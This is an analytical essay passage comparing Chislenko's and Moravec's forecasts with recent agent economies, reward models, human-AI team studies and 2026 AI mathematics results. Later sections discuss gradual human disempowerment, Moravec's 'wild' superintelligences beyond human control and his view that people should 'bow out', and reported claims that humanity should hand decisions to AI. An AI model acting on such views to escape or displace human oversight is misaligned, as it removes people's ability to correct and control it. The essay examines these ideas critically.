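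Language-model agents could trade much more widely. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues classify markets of such agents by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how freely money and economic problems can pass between them and the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate effort, an unplanned market will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. They would prefer people to design the market in advance.

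Companies have built ways for agents to pay. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The agent looks for a product that fits, and the shop and the bank can check the signed record to confirm that the agent had permission. Coinbase's x402 protocol, from the same year, handles very small payments between programs. A server answers a request with the code for "payment required", the agent pays in digital currency, and the server then supplies the data. The Web's designers had reserved that code in the 1990s without deciding how to use it. Such payments between programs are close to Chislenko's fantasy of cars paying each other at a junction.

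Agents that can pay may still buy badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. Human shoppers can also settle for the first offer, but businesses that know a widely used model has this tendency can exploit it in every copy at once.

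None of these systems yet provides the "general structure" that Chislenko expected from a machine economy. They let a program act within limits a person has set, and they run on ordinary prices rather than the personal values of his hyper-economy. Those values might have helped the customers' agents in Microsoft's market wait for a better offer.

### People as semantic sensors

Chislenko's "semantic sensors" found a practical use in training language models. A model that has learned only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. To make such a model useful, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people to write good answers and rank the model's answers. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers then trained the language model to produce answers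 that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without anyone reading them.

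Collaborative filtering saves effort in the same way as a reward model, but it can predict different ratings for different people, such as a 4 from one viewer and a 2 from another for the same film. A standard reward model gives an answer one score for everybody, which blends the tastes of its raters. The semantic sensors Chislenko predicted now exist, but without the personal table of values they were meant to fill in.

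Developers soon began to replace some of the human raters who served as sensors. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model compare answers for harmfulness using a short list of written principles. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers without relying on a person's or a model's opinion. DeepSeek's R1 model (2025) learned much of its reasoning by trying problems of this kind and receiving a reward for correct answers, so nobody had to assess the steps in between.

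Automatic grading works best where success is easy to define. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't as easily judge whether a joke is funny or a building is pleasant to live in. People still choose the principles, write many of the tests and judge work that has no answer key. A post on Joi Ito's Web, the site of a former MIT Media Lab director, describes this role from the point of view of an AI agent: "You review for taste. You approve or reject." The system then improves overnight by reading what others have built, as long as its owner has explained clearly enough what it is for.

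## Did ability come from merging with machines or from machines alone?

Moravec expected robots to develop separately until they no longer needed people. Chislenko expected abilities to pass gradually from people into the tools around them, which implies that the most capable system at any time would include both people and tools. One test of the two forecasts is whether a person working with a machine does better than the machine alone.

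### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec (1994) wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that by the 1960s, programs could reason about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and arms, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributed this difference to evolution. Human ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, reasoning seems harder than seeing and moving only because people do it badly.

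Moravec then estimated how much computing power a brain needs. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work and arrived at a billion calculations a second for the retina alone. A whole brain would take the power of about a million personal computers of the time. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take forty, and one personal computer would match a brain by about 2034. He allowed about fifty years for robots to surpass people, over four generations of robots. The table gives each generation's power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

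| Generation | Decade | MIPS | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, movement and handling of objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

If a first-generation robot got stuck because part of the kitchen was too cramped, its owner would have to give up, rearrange the kitchen or find other software. A second-generation robot would try alternatives and come to prefer the ones that worked. A third-generation robot would practise in a simulation first. If a fourth-generation robot were told that the bath was running, it would work out that the unseen tub would overflow, and it would go to turn off the tap. It could also accept a goal such as "earn a living"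 and "compile" it into a detailed program. Chislenko also used the comparison with compiling to describe tools that respond to a stated need.

The power figures are rough. In the 1993 version of the forecast, Moravec gave the fourth generation only a tenth as much computing power. In his later *Rise of the Robots*, he conceded that robotics had "failed rather completely to live up to the predictions" of earlier years, but he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050 and put the requirement at 100 trillion instructions a second. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, though, a tenfold error in the power needed moves the date by less than seven years.

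The order of the stages was a bigger problem. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec wrote that early AI researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intelligence was unconscious and that robots would have to build it up from the bottom, as evolution had. Yet language models learned advanced mathematics without first learning to work in a kitchen, while general-purpose household robots did not arrive between 2000 and 2010. Moravec was right that a reasoning machine needs an enormous store of background knowledge, but the models got much of theirs from text.

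Moravec's robots were also less isolated than Chislenko's reply suggests. In the 1993 paper, Moravec expected factory supercomputers to learn how everyday objects behave from the experience of working robots, which is close to the knowledge servers Chislenko proposed. But Moravec expected each new generation of robots to do on board the work that factory computers had done for the last one, whereas Chislenko left that work in the network.

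Moravec also expected some people to merge with machines. According to the review of *Mind Age* that Leitl forwarded, Moravec thought most people would settle into idle bliss, while a few adventurous ones would move into robot bodies or cyberspace. Merging would be a way for those few to keep up with machines that were already ahead.

### What people add to a machine's work

Chess provided an early test. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. In an open tournament in 2005, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They seem to have won because they were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Mixed teams lost this advantage as chess programs improved. A person who overruled a program was increasingly likely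 to be wrong, and almost any player would now do better to leave the program alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for similar effects in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 results to compare. On average, the combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate to large improvement. But it fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

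The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people worsened its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know birds can often tell when the AI has made a mistake, but people who do little better than chance on hotel reviews have no good basis for overruling it.

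These findings come from an earlier period, when few of the systems were language models. Most of the tasks also involved choosing between fixed options, and only about a tenth of the results came from tasks of creating something, such as a text or an image. Human–machine combinations did somewhat better on these creative tasks, but there were too few studies to establish a gain.

Later experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors difficult cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so the doctors did not measurably improve on the model's own performance.

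Members of the public did worse in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Working alone from the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some model users left out important symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. Still, the result exposes a weakness in Chislenko's view that tools outside the body are easy to connect to, because much of the information was lost between person and model even though everyone in the experiment could read and type.

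Systems that combine people and machines can work well when each has a separate job. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, a program rated breast scans for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that this method caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, with no more false alarms. The trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own accuracy, because it had no group in which the program decided alone.

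### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

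People therefore contributed most early on, by choosing a direction, and less as the work advanced. It is unclear from Alpöge's account whether their guidance was essential or only saved time, because Claude did not attempt the same proof without it. People also could not have done much of the checking by hand. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

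OpenAI got its results with much less guidance. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on roughly 9% of them. This is very close to Chislenko's hope that people would state a need and leave the rest to the tool.

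People still contributed before and after. Mathematicians had posed the problems and written the papers that models learn mathematics from. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody had to check the rest by reading the argument or writing the code.

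Running a research programme also requires deciding what to study next. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Claude did not lead the other 74%, so people were still central to most of the work. Their role in the 26% that Claude led is harder to judge, because supervision could mean examining every experiment or glancing at the final result.

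At least in mathematics, the best results of 2026 owe much more to the machine than to a close connection between the machine and a person. A defender of Chislenko could object that the machine is already a mixture, because it learned from centuries of human writing. Chislenko wrote in the companion essay that he identified "more with my writings than with bacteria in my stomach". By that standard, the model contains a little of every author whose work trained it. But training blends millions of authors and gives none of them any say in what the model does next, so it is more like the inheritance in Moravec's forecast than a merger.

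### What happens to people who add little

Chislenko's reassurance about successive stages of evolution goes beyond his examples of plants and pedestrians. In the passage on the Transhumanism Wiki, he adds that multi-celled organisms did not drive out single-celled ones, and that successive stages "build symbiotic relationships in most areas of common interest" and otherwise ignore each other. The companion essay does not contain this passage. The passage would suit a reply to Moravec, whose robots raise the question of whether a new stage drives out earlier ones, but that is not enough to attribute it to "Networking in the Mind Age".

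In Chislenko's examples, the newer group depends on the older one or overlaps with it, which may not be true of machines and humans. Animals need plants for food, and many depend on single-celled organisms to digest it. Drivers are pedestrians as soon as they park. Horses are a less comforting example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They were never in mortal conflict with tractors and cars, but farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed.

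Competition could have a similar effect inside a mixed system. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined minds that hand over one function after another to cheaper, specialised modules. The result might be a highly capable society with no conscious beings in it. A company can face the same pressure well short of that outcome. If a program takes a second to make a decision and a person takes a minute to approve it, the pair can make about 1,400 decisions in 24 hours, while the program alone could make 86,400. If the person's corrections are also usually wrong, as with the hotel reviews, human approval makes the company's decisions worse as well as slower.

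But selection favors whatever the environment rewards, and people still control much of what gets rewarded. Audiences follow human chess players although a program on a phone could beat them all. A law can require a doctor's signature or a human judge. Bostrom himself proposed very large-scale coordination by an authority strong enough to stop competition from deciding the outcome. Such rules must bind every serious competitor, however, because a country that drops the human signature becomes faster than those that keep it.

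In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs, people lose the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without any machine seizing power, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks. Losing influence in one area can also make people more likely to lose it in another. For example, a company with few employees could use its profits to lobby for laws that weaken the employees it still has.

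Moravec had already sketched an answer in 1994. He agreed that robots would push people out of essential work, and expected wealth to then concentrate among the owners of industry. But he thought voters would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". Robots would not be allowed to vote. The law would build rules of conduct into the software of automated companies, require the companies to act together against outlaws, and split up any that grew too large. On this view, people can keep control without being productive, much as retired people now vote and own property. They might also have capable AI advisers to warn them when their influence was slipping.

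The comparison with pensioners is limited, because today's pensioners live among workers who hope to retire themselves. A government funded by robot companies would depend less on its citizens' consent. Several oil-rich monarchies give their people generous benefits and little political power. Norway remains a democracy, but it was one before it found oil. Moravec's plan therefore seems most likely to work if voters secure their rights while the economy still needs their work.

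Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. In *Robot*, he distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which could support people for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human control. He expected the future to belong to the wild ones, but he was not very alarmed. He saw the machines as humanity's "mind children" and thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

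### Altman's merge and the dispute over decisions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended a view closer to Chislenko's. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that the merger of people and machines had already started, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He thought it might continue through electrodes in the brain or simply through close friendship with a chatbot. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a company that works on connections between brains and computers.

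Altman's examples resemble Chislenko's fyborg, but his reasoning is nearly the opposite. Unlike Chislenko, he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, so he called a merge probably the best case. His examples are also weak evidence that merging produces ability, since a phone may direct what its owner does without making that person more capable.

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed over the question of influence. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming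 Anthropic. Altman's position is hard to reconcile with his 2017 essay, since people whose search engines determine what they think are not fully in charge.

Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a welfare office where one program drafts the rules, another screens applicants and a third handles appeals, because each program completes a task but together they decide who gets help.
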